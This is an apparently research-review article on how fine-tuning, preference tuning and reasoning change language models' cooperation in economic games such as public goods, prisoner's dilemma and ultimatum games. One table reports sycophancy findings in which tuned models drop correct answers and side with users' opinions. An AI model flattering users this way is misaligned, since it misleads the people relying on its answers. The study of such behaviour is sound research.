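The base models averaged 54% in the donation game, close to what random choice would give, but only InternLM2 and Zephyr were individually near half. The others nearly always gave or almost never did. SmolLM2, DeepSeekMath and Tülu 3 account for about 87% of the average drop from base to aligned models in that game. In the public goods game, the aligned models in the other four lineages contributed more than their base models, 47% against 28% on average, although the gap was small in Olmo 3.

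The three lineages with the big falls started from base models that cooperated almost regardless of the payoffs. SmolLM2's base model took the cooperative action more than 99% of the time in all five games. In the traveler's dilemma, it named amounts close to the lowest allowed. A generous model could behave like this, but so could one that kept picking the same option regardless of what it meant. If the base models were following a fixed habit, SFT may have taught them to respond to the game rather than made them less generous. Tülu 3 starts from a Llama 3.1 base, so its fall fits the claim by Lekeas and Stamatopoulos that instruction tuning restrains a pull towards cooperation in Llama-3-8B, but a fixed habit would explain the fall equally well.

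### What a longer history does

When models could see forty rounds instead of two, cooperation fell by an average of 1.2 points in the base models, 8.1 in the SFT models and 10.9 in the aligned models. These averages weight the six two-choice games equally. Several of the same researchers had earlier called this decline the memory curse. It appeared in all seven SFT models and all seven aligned models, while five of the seven base models cooperated slightly more when they could see more rounds.

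Most of the change came with SFT. With the longer history, the aligned models declined 9.8 points more than the base models, and the SFT models declined 6.9 points more, about 71% of that gap. The further 2.8 points could be chance, since the 95% interval includes zero. By contrast, InternLM2's base model lost 7.6 points with the longer history and its aligned version lost only 2.8.

Liu and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which a player stops cooperating after a partner defects, the partner may defect in response, and a group that is slow to forgive can settle into defection. In self-play, however, changing the checkpoint replaces every player at once, so an SFT model might cooperate less either because it is less willing to or because its partners defected first.

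To separate these, they showed SFT and aligned models identical records from earlier public goods games and compared their choices with the records visible and hidden. When the prompt said play would probably continue, seeing the records lowered contributions by 16.3 points in the SFT models and 22.0 in the aligned ones. When it said this was the final round, contributions fell by 15.7 points in the SFT models and 12.0 in the aligned ones. Contributing can't raise a player's payoff in a final round, whatever the records show, so the models were reacting to how others had behaved. Hiding the records also shortened the prompt, which could itself have affected contributions.

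Tuned models also responded more to being told whether the game would continue. With the same scripted history, telling models that another round was 99% likely, rather than that play was ending, raised restraint in the common-pool game by 6.2 points in base models, 14.0 in SFT models and 25.1 in aligned models. So tuning may have made these models more sensitive to the rules and the other players, which could raise or lower cooperation depending on the game.

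### Single decisions and the traveler's dilemma

Preference-tuned models looked kinder when they made a single decision. Aligned models contributed 8.6 points more than SFT models in the one-shot public goods game and volunteered 2.7 points more often in the volunteer's dilemma. Over 200 rounds, they instead contributed 0.8 points less and volunteered 7.3 points less often. Moving to repeated play reduced the aligned model's cooperation relative to the SFT model in all seven lineages for the volunteer's dilemma, but only in some lineages for the other games. This fits the argument by Shapira and colleagues that tuning favours behaviour people approve of, an argument that applies better to a first move than to the reactions that follow.

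One-shot figures for a base model are available only for the Nemotron lineage. Averaged over the six games with two choices, the base model cooperated 57.8% of the time, the SFT version 39.0% and the RLHF version 50.6%. SFT made this model less cooperative even with no history of play, and RLHF reversed a little over half of the drop.

The traveler's dilemma gave the opposite result to the other games. Two players each name a claim and both receive the lower one, but the lower claimant also gets a bonus and the higher claimant loses the same amount. In one setting the highest claim is 9 and the bonus is 1.7. If both claim 9, each gets 9, but if one claims 8 instead, that player gets 9.7 and the other gets 6.3. Each player therefore has a reason to undercut the other. If both keep reasoning this way, they end up at the minimum claim of 2 and earn far less, so a high claim is the cooperative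 choice.

On a scale from 0 for the lowest claim to 100 for the highest, base models averaged 40, SFT models 67 and aligned models 62. SFT raised claims in every lineage except Nemotron. The tuned models may have trusted their partner more, or they may not have reasoned all the way through the undercutting argument. Either way, tuning doesn't make models play more selfishly in every game.

### Seven stages in one lineage

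Nemotron-Cascade has more published checkpoints than the other lineages, so Liu and colleagues followed it beyond RLHF. They used a slightly different set of 82 payoff settings, but the table averages results over the same six games.

| Stage | One decision | Two rounds visible | Forty rounds visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 57.8% | 60.9% | 54.5% |
| SFT | 39.0% | 56.4% | 45.8% |
| RLHF | 50.6% | 58.6% | 38.7% |
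| Reinforcement learning on following instructions | 66.1% | 67.6% | 55.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on maths | 63.4% | 69.1% | 57.5% |
| Reinforcement learning on code | 59.9% | 63.1% | 55.5% |
| Reinforcement learning on software repair | 60.4% | 64.7% | 54.3% |

When the model could see forty rounds of history, its cooperation fell during SFT and RLHF, then rose by 17 points when it was rewarded for meeting explicit constraints in its instructions. The final model cooperated almost exactly as often as the base model, but its cooperation still dropped more with a longer history (10.4 points, against 6.4 for the base model), so the later training had not fully removed the stronger reaction to history.

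The instruction-following stage also made the model much less responsive to payoffs. Across the five games with identical players, the fitted fall in cooperation as payoffs became less favourable shrank from 12.6 points to 0.8, then grew again in later stages. A model that cooperates regardless of payoffs might be easy for a tough opponent to exploit, but games between copies of the same model can't test that. These results cover only one model lineage, but they show that a comparison between a base model and a "tuned" model can depend on which stage of post-training the tuned model comes from.

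### Agreement and cooperation in the same checkpoints

Olmo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B appear in both the sycophancy studies and *CoopShift*, so we can compare how their sycophancy and cooperation changed. The first three rows of the table give sycophancy scores from Yang and colleagues, and the last row gives the average cooperation rate from Liu and colleagues over the five games with identical players, with forty rounds visible.

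| Measure (%) | Olmo 3: base | SFT | DPO | Tülu 3: base | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 |
| Sides with the user's opinion | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 |
| Sycophantic advice | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 |
| Cooperates in games | 42.5 | 25.5 | 25.6 | 93.5 | 41.3 | 34.9 |

SFT made both models more agreeable in opinions and advice but less cooperative in games. DPO left Olmo 3's cooperation unchanged, even though Blank and colleagues found that DPO more than doubled how often the model gave way to pushback. If tuning made models nicer in general, these measures should rise together. At SFT, only the pushback score from Yang and colleagues moved in the same direction as cooperation, and both fell.

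This comparison is rough because it covers only two lineages and combines separate experiments. It also doesn't settle whether tuned models haggle softly, because the games had no opening offers, private price limits or concessions, and withholding points after a partner defects may be punishment rather than toughness. All the models in *CoopShift* were small, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, so a much larger commercial model could behave differently.

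### Tuned models compared with people

Tuned models can cooperate less than their base models and still cooperate more than people do. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) report that tuned models cooperated more than people. They had five small open models, at least four of them instruction-tuned, play a repeated prisoner's dilemma for 100 rounds. In the existing human data they used for comparison, people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when partners changed.

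Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round, whether its partner stayed fixed or changed. Gemma 7B cooperated 93% of the time with a fixed partner and 88% with changing partners, and Falcon 7B stayed above 87% in both conditions. Microsoft's Phi Mini was the exception, cooperating less than people with a fixed partner (28.0%) and more than people with changing partners (50.0%). Unlike people, most of the models did not become more cautious when they were unlikely to meet the same partner again. Gao and Raffo also cite earlier work by Fontana and colleagues, which found that some larger models cooperated more than people.

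A serious weakness of their experiment is that Blue always meant cooperate and came first in the list of actions, so a model that always answered "B" because of a response bias would count as a perfect cooperator. The prompt also told the model that it was a human with limited ability to work out the best strategy. The experiment included no base models, so we can't attribute the high cooperation to tuning.

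These rates are far above the 10% average for aligned models in the *CoopShift* donation game, although the models are of similar size. The payoffs may explain part of the gap. In Gao and Raffo's game, mutual cooperation pays three times as much as mutual defection, while in a typical donation setting it pays only 30% more. The answer format probably matters too. Gao and Raffo asked for a single letter with no reasoning, while the *CoopShift* models wrote a rationale first. A similar change ended Llama-3-70B's cooperation in Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's experiments.

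## Do reasoning models cooperate less in social dilemmas?

Asking a chat-tuned model to reason before it acts can stop it from cooperating. In the cooperative-override experiments, Llama-3-70B went from always cooperating to always defecting when prompted to reason step by step. Li and Shirado found a similar effect in GPT-4o. After comparing commercial reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts, they concluded that reasoning favours individual gain over cooperation. Experiments from 2026 complicate that conclusion, because newer models defect in one-shot dilemmas whether or not they reason, and many cooperate readily when cooperation benefits them.

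### Adding reasoning to GPT-4o

Li and Shirado started with the one-shot public goods game, in which contributing 100 points returns 50 to the contributor. GPT-4o played it 100 times in each condition. The prompt listed the payoffs, set no goal, and described everything else, including the best strategy and any future interaction, as uncertain. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly and in 33% when it wrote 15 reasoning steps before answering. Most of that drop came with the first few steps, since writing five or six cut the rate by about 60%.

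In one trial with five reasoning steps, GPT-4o clarified its objective, worked out the consequences of contributing and of keeping, compared them, and finally considered uncertainty and maximized self-interest. The prompt hadn't mentioned self-interest. Writing out the steps may help a model see that keeping yields more, but it may also lead the model to state a selfish goal and then follow it in the rest of its answer.

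Li and Shirado also tried reflection, in which they showed GPT-4o its first answer and told it to "Reflect on your previous response. Consider the outcomes and respond again." Cooperation fell by 57.7%, to roughly 40%. This is weaker evidence that reasoning is responsible, because asking a model to answer again can make it switch for no good reason, as Olmo 3 did when Blank and colleagues questioned its correct answers. GPT-4o contributed almost every time at first, so nearly any switch would lower its cooperation rate. Giving the same prompt to a model that usually keeps its points would help test this, by showing whether its cooperation rises.

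### Ten models in six games

The second experiment compared reasoning and non-reasoning versions of models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Anthropic and Qwen. (An earlier preprint covered the first four developers.) Three of the games measure cooperation: the dictator game, the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game. The other three measure willingness to punish. One is the ultimatum game, and the other two work as follows:

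- In second-party punishment, the model has given 50 points to a partner, who received double and gave nothing back. It can pay 6 points to take 30 from the partner.
- In third-party punishment, the model sees one player take points from another and can pay 6 points to take 30 from the taker.

The table lists the non-reasoning version's result first, then the reasoning version's. The dictator column shows the average share given away, the ultimatum column shows the average lowest acceptable offer, and the other columns show the percentage of trials in which the model cooperated or punished.

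| Pair | Dictator | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Ultimatum | Second-party | Third-party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1 | 49.6, 42.0 | 95, 16 | 96, 20 | 10.0, 6.8 | 13, 4 | 98, 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash-Thinking | 47.3, 29.7 | 96, 3 | 100, 2 | 9.2, 7.6 | 100, 74 | 100, 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3, R1 | 48.8, 27.6 | 3, 0 | 23, 0 | 10.0, 21.9 | 90, 79 | 95, 100 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 41.0, 32.1 | 100, 96 | 99, 93 | 20.1, 22.1 | 92, 74 | 97, 100 |
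| Qwen3-30B, thinking off and on | 50.0, 9.9 | 100, 0 | 64, 0 | 27.5, 21.2 | 96, 57 | 100, 59 |

The reasoning version cooperated less in all 15 comparisons, but the size of the drop varied widely. Claude still cooperated with reasoning, and its rate fell by only 4 percentage points in the prisoner's dilemma and 6 in the public goods game. DeepSeek-V3, a chat-tuned model, already defected in 97% of its prisoner's dilemma trials without reasoning.

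Some of the high rates may come from the order of the options, since option A was always the cooperative or punishing choice. Li and Shirado acknowledge that they didn't randomize the order. In the four two-option games, Gemini 2.0 Flash chose A in 396 of 400 trials. Option order can't be the whole explanation, though, because the same model gave away nearly half its points in the dictator game, where it had to name a number.

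The punishment results are inconsistent. All five reasoning versions punished less when they were the victim. When the victim was someone else, the OpenAI, Google and Qwen models punished less with reasoning, while the DeepSeek and Claude models punished slightly more. With reasoning, the lowest ultimatum offer that the DeepSeek and Claude models would accept rose, while Qwen's fell. The small drops in the OpenAI and Google models could be due to chance. Li and Shirado suggest that the effect of reasoning on punishment depends on how each developer built its model.

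GPT-4o's results were also odd. It punished a partner who had cheated it in only 13% of trials but punished on behalf of a stranger in 98%. DeepSeek-R1's results are the hardest to explain by selfishness alone. It never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma or the public goods game, but it did three things that a player concerned only with its own points would not do: it gave away 27.6% of its points in the dictator game, gave up points to punish on behalf of a stranger in every trial, and demanded an average ultimatum offer of 21.9.

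### Groups that mix GPT-4o and o1

If reasoning models keep more for themselves, they might just be playing better. To test this, Li and Shirado had groups of four models play a ten-round public goods game, 100 times for each mix of GPT-4o and o1. After each round, the players learned how many had contributed and what they had earned. The prompt did not include the number of rounds.

Groups of four GPT-4o players earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of four o1 players earned 740. These totals seem to leave out the 100-point endowment each player received every round, because four players who always contributed would gain exactly 4,000 points on top of their endowments. With endowments included, the totals are about 7,900 and 4,700, so the relative gap is still large but much smaller than in the reported totals.

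In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners, at least in the early rounds. But free-riding earns more than full cooperation only while the partners keep contributing, and GPT-4o's contributions declined over the rounds, faster in groups with more o1 players. A group with two of each model started with a 57.5% contribution rate and ended below 50%.

GPT-4o also influenced o1, which contributed somewhat more when the two were grouped together, but the increase was too small to make up for the loss. The more o1 players a group had, the less it earned overall, and o1 players did worse than they would have in a fully cooperating group.

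This experiment is good evidence that a low-contributing model can make its partners cooperate less. It is weaker evidence about the effect of reasoning, because GPT-4o and o1 may differ in other ways, and any player that kept its points could have had the same effect on GPT-4o.

### A repeated game with the option to punish

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, seven copies of one model played 15 rounds, each starting every round with 20 tokens. In each round, players chose one of two groups, then decided how much to contribute to their group's pot, which was multiplied by 1.6 and split equally among the members. Only one of the groups let members reward or punish each other, which gave them a way to deal with free-riders.

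After that, players in the group with sanctions could spend up to 20 extra tokens on rewarding or punishing the others. Each token spent added 1 token to another player's payoff or took away 3. If nobody punished, each player earned 52 tokens a round when everyone contributed everything and 40 when nobody contributed.

The design borrows from an experiment on people by Gürerk and colleagues, whose participants contributed 18.3 tokens on average. These are the averages for the models:

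| Model | Tokens contributed (of 20) | Choices of the group with sanctions | Contributions of 5 or less | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.71 | 99.6% | 0% | 46.83 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.88 | 58.9% | 0% | 41.40 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.34 | 98.5% | 0% | 45.71 |
| GPT-4o | 13.71 | 97.5% | 0% | 48.07 |
| o1-mini | 5.39 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 39.83 |
| o1-preview | 9.24 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 43.49 |
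| o3-mini, low effort | 9.28 | 42.9% | 7.2% | 43.71 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.07 | 100% | 0% | 41.47 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.57 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 36.95 |

The four ordinary models contributed more than any of the reasoning models and sustained or increased their contributions over the 15 rounds. Among the reasoning models, o1-mini groups' contributions fell towards zero, while o3-mini at low and medium effort stayed close to a fixed contribution of about 10 tokens. The o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini groups swung between cooperating and defecting, but the researchers could afford only one run of each, so we can't tell how typical those swings are.

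All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, while the ordinary models came from three developers, so the comparison could reflect OpenAI's training as much as reasoning. The three settings of o3-mini differ only in the amount of reasoning, and average contributions rose with effort, from 9.28 to 11.07 to 12.57. This is the opposite of what we would expect if reasoning reduced cooperation.

Earnings fell as reasoning effort rose, apparently because the players punished each other more. Each contributed token adds 0.6 to the group's total, so an average contribution of 12.57 should have earned high-effort o3-mini players about 47.5 tokens each per round. They earned 36.95, less than if everyone had kept everything. Each punishment token removes one token from the punisher and three from the target, while a reward only moves a token from one player to another. The ratio of punishments to rewards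 also rose with effort, from 0.22 to 0.71 to 0.88. People in the earlier experiment had a higher ratio, 1.66, but they also contributed far more.

The researchers repeated the game with different payoffs using Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini, with one run for each change. Llama always contributed at least 86% of its endowment. o1-mini's contributions were erratic, at 27% in the original game, where the multiplier was 1.6, 20% when it was 1.2, and only 7% when it was 2.5. Keeping everything pays best in a single round at all three values, but a model that weighed the payoffs closely would be unlikely to contribute least when contributions were most productive. When the prompt was about a community project, o1-mini's free-riding fell from 69.3% to 45.7% of decisions.

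### The reasons the models gave

In the same experiment, the prompts asked every model to include a short justification for each decision in its answer. These justifications are separate from the long reasoning that reasoning-trained models write before they answer, and a model may make one up to fit its choice. The researchers used GPT-4o to sort the justifications into 15 types and compared the four ordinary models, which became increasingly cooperative, with o1-mini, which increasingly defected.

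When deciding how much to contribute, the cooperative models mentioned fostering cooperation in 91.5% of their justifications, compared with 28.1% for the reasoning model o1-mini. The cooperative models mentioned free-riding in 0.1% of justifications and the Nash equilibrium in 3.6%, while o1-mini mentioned them in 28.3% and 35.9%. But economic reasons, which include maximizing one's own payoff, were about equally common, at 86.4% for the cooperative models and 92.0% for o1-mini. The cooperative models also considered earnings, and seem to have expected cooperation to produce them.

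That expectation was partly wrong. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B said it contributed 20 tokens to maximize the project's earnings and therefore its own payoff. But in a group of seven, a player who contributes 20 tokens gets back fewer than 5. Contributing could still be worthwhile if it won rewards or encouraged others, which Llama also mentioned. o1-mini wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff", which is correct for a single round without sanctions. Over 15 rounds, though, its groups earned less than any group of ordinary models.

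### Newer models defect with or without reasoning

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models and found that the difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models had largely disappeared. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 at low reasoning effort, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning on and off, a chat-tuned Qwen3-30B model and the much older GPT-4o. The models played the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveler's dilemma, with instructions to maximize their own points.

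In the one-shot games, all the modern models except GPT-4o defected consistently, usually in every trial. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three games but kept its points in roughly 80% of public goods trials.

The evidence about non-reasoning models is narrower than it looks, because Tewolde and colleagues asked every model except the non-reasoning Gemini to think step by step. That included the Qwen model, which isn't a reasoning model. Only Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning off had to answer without writing anything first, and it also defected.

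The researchers speculate that developers now train all their models on reasoning traces, whether or not the finished model reasons. Olmo 3 fits this idea, because even its base model saw reasoning traces late in pretraining. A simpler explanation is the difference in prompts. Li and Shirado set no goal, while Tewolde and colleagues told the models to maximize their own points, which in a one-shot dilemma means defecting. But the instruction can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o received it too.

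### Rules that restore cooperation

Defection in a single round doesn't mean that a model will defect under other rules. Tewolde and colleagues added four kinds of mechanism to the same games:

- Repetition lets the same players meet again with an 80% chance after each round, so that they can respond to each other's past choices.
- Reputation gives players a new partner each round and shows them the partner's record. A fuller version also shows the records of that partner's past partners.
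- Mediation lets players hand their decision to a third party whose rules everyone knows in advance.
- Contracts make players pay each other depending on what they do.

For mediation and contracts, each model proposed its own version and the players voted on which to use. In the prisoner's dilemma they played, each player earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the cooperator earns 0. Suppose a contract makes a lone defector pay 2 to the cooperator. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 1 instead of 3, and cooperating against a defector earns 2 instead of 0, so a player earns 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does.

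A mediator can promise to cooperate when both players delegate, and to defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone. If your opponent delegates, you earn 2 by delegating and 1 by defecting. If your opponent defects, you earn 1 either way. Delegating is therefore never worse than defecting and sometimes better.

The table gives average payoffs over the four games, scaled so that 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the average after a simulation that repeatedly shifts the population towards the models that earn the most.

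| Mechanism | All models | Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning on | Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning off | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, full records | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.09 | n/a |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.20 | n/a |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.06 | 1.14 | 1.00 |

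(Gemini's payoff can exceed 1 under contracts because other players may pay it.)

Contracts and mediation worked best, and reasoning made little difference to Gemini's payoff under either. Contracts did better than mediation mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the mediator. Once selection reduced the share of weaker models, the two mechanisms did equally well, and repetition did almost as well. Without any mechanism, selection drove out the more cooperative players.

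In theory, all these mechanisms can support full cooperation among self-interested players, although everyone defecting is also an equilibrium. The models had much more difficulty with some than others. With reputation, they cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record yet. Under repetition, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen still defected often in the first round of the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, even though the players were likely to meet again. When the models cooperated, the reasons they gave most often were maximizing their own payoff and playing an equilibrium strategy.

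### When cooperation is the best move

*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether models cooperate when they should. It compared an older group of models (Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) with a newer group (Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2). Each model played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, presented as a choice between a green and a blue investment project. Mutual cooperation earned each player 5 points and mutual defection 3. If only one player defected, the defector earned 7 and the other player 2.

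The partner was a script, so the researchers could vary three things. Before the game, they described the partner as cooperative, competitive or unknown. During the game, the partner followed either a generous strategy, which always rewarded cooperation and often forgave defection, or an extortionate one, which cooperated just enough to keep the model cooperating while taking advantage of it. After each round, the model saw a picture of the partner's face. A cooperative partner looked happy after mutual cooperation, for example, while a competitive one looked happy after exploiting the model.

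The newer models weren't less cooperative overall. Their average cooperation rates ranged from 52.3% to 56.7%, while the older models' ranged from 42.9% (GPT-4o) to 56.8% (Claude 3.5). The newer models distinguished sharply between generous and extortionate partners, cooperating 91.2% of the time with the former and 17.7% with the latter. The corresponding figures for the older models, in an analysis that also included people, were 74.4% and 33.4%. The 33.4% may be an error, because the paper gives the same figure for partners with a bad reputation.

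Reputation affected cooperation in both groups. The newer models cooperated 61.9% of the time with partners described as cooperative and 41.5% with those described as competitive. Facial expressions affected the older models' cooperation but had no overall effect on the newer ones, apart from a small effect on Gemini 3. The partner's actions seem to have influenced the newer models more than its appearance did.

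The most informative test was the harmony game, in which cooperating earns a player more whatever the other does, so even a selfish player should always cooperate. The newer models did so in every run, while the older ones cooperated only about 60% of the time. In one case, GPT-4o explained that it defected because its partner had a competitive reputation and both had defected in the previous round. It was applying a lesson from the prisoner's dilemma to a game where defecting could only lower its score.

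De Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the groups differ in more than reasoning. The newer models also differed in training data, preference tuning, size and safety training. In the main game, the newer models had to explain every choice, while the older models played most of their runs without explanations. With reduced thinking budgets, the newer models still beat the older ones on the harmony game, which suggests that some of the improvement came from training rather than from longer reasoning when deciding.

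The newer models behaved differently from each other in the final round. Cooperating with a generous partner is worthwhile as long as the partner can still respond, but in round 20 a defector could earn 7 instead of 5 with no consequences. GPT-5.2 always defected against generous partners in the last round, and Claude 4.6 always cooperated. Gemini 3 mostly cooperated with partners who had a good reputation and was less consistent with the rest. An opponent who knew which model it faced could plan for this behavior.

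### Comparisons that isolate reasoning

Only some of these results come from varying how much the same model reasons. The others compare models that differ in their training, age or developer.

| Comparison | What differs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with and without reasoning steps (Li and Shirado) | Prompt only | Contributions fell from 96% to 33% |
| Claude 3.7 with thinking off and on (Li and Shirado) | Reasoning setting only | Contributions fell from 99% to 93% |
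| Qwen3-30B with thinking off and on (Li and Shirado) | Reasoning setting only | Contributions fell from 64% to 0% |
| o3-mini at three effort levels (*Corrupted by Reasoning*) | Reasoning setting only | Contributions rose from 46% to 63% of the endowment |
| Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning off and on (Tewolde and colleagues) | Reasoning setting and step-by-step prompt | Both defected in one-shot games |
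| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 (Li and Shirado) | Later training | Contributions fell from 23% to 0% |
| GPT-4o and o1 (Li and Shirado) | Product | Contributions fell from 96% to 20% |
| Ordinary models and OpenAI reasoning models (*Corrupted by Reasoning*) | Product and often developer | Ordinary models contributed more |
| Older and newer models (de Melo and colleagues) | Product generation | Newer models cooperated more reliably when it paid |

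The first five comparisons gave mixed results. Reasoning sharply reduced cooperation in GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, hardly affected it in Claude 3.7 and Gemini 3 Flash, and was associated with higher contributions in o3-mini. Two of these results are limited because Gemini barely cooperated to begin with and o3-mini played only once at high effort. Still, writing more reasoning doesn't have a consistent effect on cooperation.

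These comparisons also can't show what reasoning training does, because they hold the model's training fixed. The *CoopShift* lineages are better evidence, but their results are mixed. Reinforcement learning on maths barely changed Nemotron-Cascade's cooperation but nearly ended DeepSeekMath's contributions to the public good.

### Is "selfish" the right word?

In a one-shot dilemma, a player told to maximize its points makes the same move as a selfish player. Tewolde and colleagues gave their models that instruction, so the models' defections are weak evidence of what they would do without it. "Selfish" fits Li and Shirado's results better, because their prompt set no goal and the reasoning models still mostly kept their points.

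Self-interest explains only some of the reasoning models' behaviour. A purely selfish model would give nothing in the dictator game, but the reasoning models gave between 9.9% and 42.0%. It also wouldn't give up points to punish someone for mistreating a stranger, which the reasoning models did in at least 59% of trials. The models seem to be responding to each type of game more than following a general preference for keeping points. A model that has seen many textbook discussions of the prisoner's dilemma might defect in that game because defection is the standard answer, and be generous in the dictator game because an even or partial split is common there. This is a guess, but it would explain why DeepSeek-R1 never cooperated and still gave away more than a quarter of its points.

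Older chat models also did not always cooperate out of generosity. Tewolde and colleagues saw GPT-4o identify one action as better in every case and then choose at random to stay unpredictable. Random play looks half cooperative in a dilemma, but it also produces mistakes in a harmony game.

Saying that the 2026 models follow the payoffs more closely is more accurate than saying they cooperate less. They defect when defecting earns them more, cooperate with partners who reward it and accept contracts that make cooperation profitable. This description is only approximate, since Claude 4.6 passed up a free gain in the last round and GPT-5.2 sometimes defected at the start of repeated games where cooperation could have earned it more.

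One could separate the two explanations by giving the same models the same dilemmas with a different goal, such as maximizing the group's total points. A model that follows payoffs should then contribute everything, and reasoning should make it more likely to do so, while a model with a selfish habit would still keep its points. The main experiments in these four studies don't include that condition.

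## What do the models offer and refuse in the ultimatum game?

In a social dilemma, a self-interested player keeps its points. In the ultimatum game, what a self-interested player does depends on its role. The proposer offers as little as it can, and the responder accepts almost anything. If reasoning moves models closer to what game theory predicts, a reasoning model should make low offers as proposer and accept them as responder.

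### The two roles

Suppose two players split 10 units in whole numbers. In theory, the proposer offers 1 and the responder accepts. A player who works this out might cut its offer from 5 to 1 and lower the minimum it would accept from 3 to 1.

Other motives produce different pairs of behaviour:

| What drives the player | As proposer | As responder |
|---|---|---|
| Its own payoff, expecting the same of the other side | Offers 1 | Accepts 1 or more |
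| Wanting a large share | Offers little | Refuses low offers |
| Wanting to please | Offers 5 or more | Accepts 1 or more |
| Wanting an equal split | Offers about 5 | Refuses low offers |

Each behaviour appears in two rows, so a test of one role can't identify the motive.

The best offer also depends on who receives it. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) summarizes research showing that people often refuse offers below 20% of the pot and that proposers offer around 40% on average. If the pot is 10 units and responders accept 1 unit 30% of the time, 2 units 50%, 3 units 85%, 4 units 95% and 5 units always, then offers of 1 to 5 earn the proposer an average of 2.7, 4, 5.95, 5.7 and 5, so the best offer is 3. A model that reasons well might offer 3 to a person and 1 to a program that accepts any offer above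 zero.

The responder moves last, so it doesn't have to predict an opponent, and it loses the offer if it refuses. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) describes such refusals with a formula from the economists Fehr and Schmidt. A player who receives *x* while the other receives a larger amount *y* values the result at *x* − α(*y* − *x*), where α measures how much the player dislikes being behind. With 10 units to split, accepting is worth *x* − α(10 − 2*x*) and refusing is worth 0, so the player accepts when *x* is above 10α / (1 + 2α). If α is 0.5, that threshold is 2.5, so the player refuses 2 and accepts 3. The threshold rises toward 5 as α grows but never passes it, so dislike of being behind cannot explain refusing an equal split.

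A second parameter, β, measures how much a player dislikes being ahead. A proposer with β above one half prefers an equal split even when the other side can't refuse, while one with a lower β offers as little as it thinks the responder will take. To tell these motives apart, researchers often run the ultimatum game alongside the dictator game, in which the responder can't refuse. A generous player gives in both games, while one that gives only to avoid a refusal offers more in the ultimatum game.

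### Ten models as proposers

Polachek and colleagues tested ten models in both games, choosing them partly because they differ in reasoning. They borrowed the design from a 2011 experiment by Andersen and colleagues in villages in northeast India, where pots ranged from 20 to 20,000 rupees, or about 1.6 to 1,600 hours of local wages. They added a pot of 200,000 rupees and told each model that it already had either nothing or 493 rupees. Each model answered 150 times in each of 20 conditions.

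Only five of the ten offered consistently more when the other side could refuse. The table gives the average share of the pot offered over the four stakes that the villagers also faced. (The paper labels two of the models GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1, but its list of the versions it queried shows GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.)

| Model | Kind | Ultimatum offer | Dictator gift | More when the other side can refuse? |
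|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Chat-tuned | 28% | 14% | Yes |
| GPT-4 | Chat-tuned | 23% | 49% | No |
| GPT-4o | Chat-tuned | 34% | 46% | No |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Chat-tuned | 2% | 8% | No |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Optional reasoning | 20% | 4% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Optional reasoning | 37% | 39% | No |
| GPT-5 | Reasoning-trained | 45% | 31% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning-trained | 38% | 24% | Yes |
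| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning-trained | 4% | 0% | Yes |
| Kimi K1.5 | Reasoning-trained | 6% | 37% | No |

The sorting of models by kind is approximate. Polachek and colleagues describe DeepSeek-R1 as the only one of the ten that writes out its reasoning before answering, but the developers of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K1.5 also trained them to reason. The two Claude models reason at length only when the user turns that setting on, and the researchers don't say whether they did.

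Three of the four reasoning-trained models offered more when the other side could refuse, as did one of the four chat-tuned models. This is weak evidence of a difference. If the five models that offered more had been picked at random, they would have included at least three of the four reasoning-trained models about a quarter of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model in the group, also offered more at every stake except the largest.

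Reasoning-trained and chat-tuned models made similar offers, averaging 23% and 22%, and each group included a model that offered almost nothing and one that offered more than a third. The villagers offered 19%. GPT-5 was the most generous proposer of the ten, so reasoning training doesn't reliably make a model offer less.

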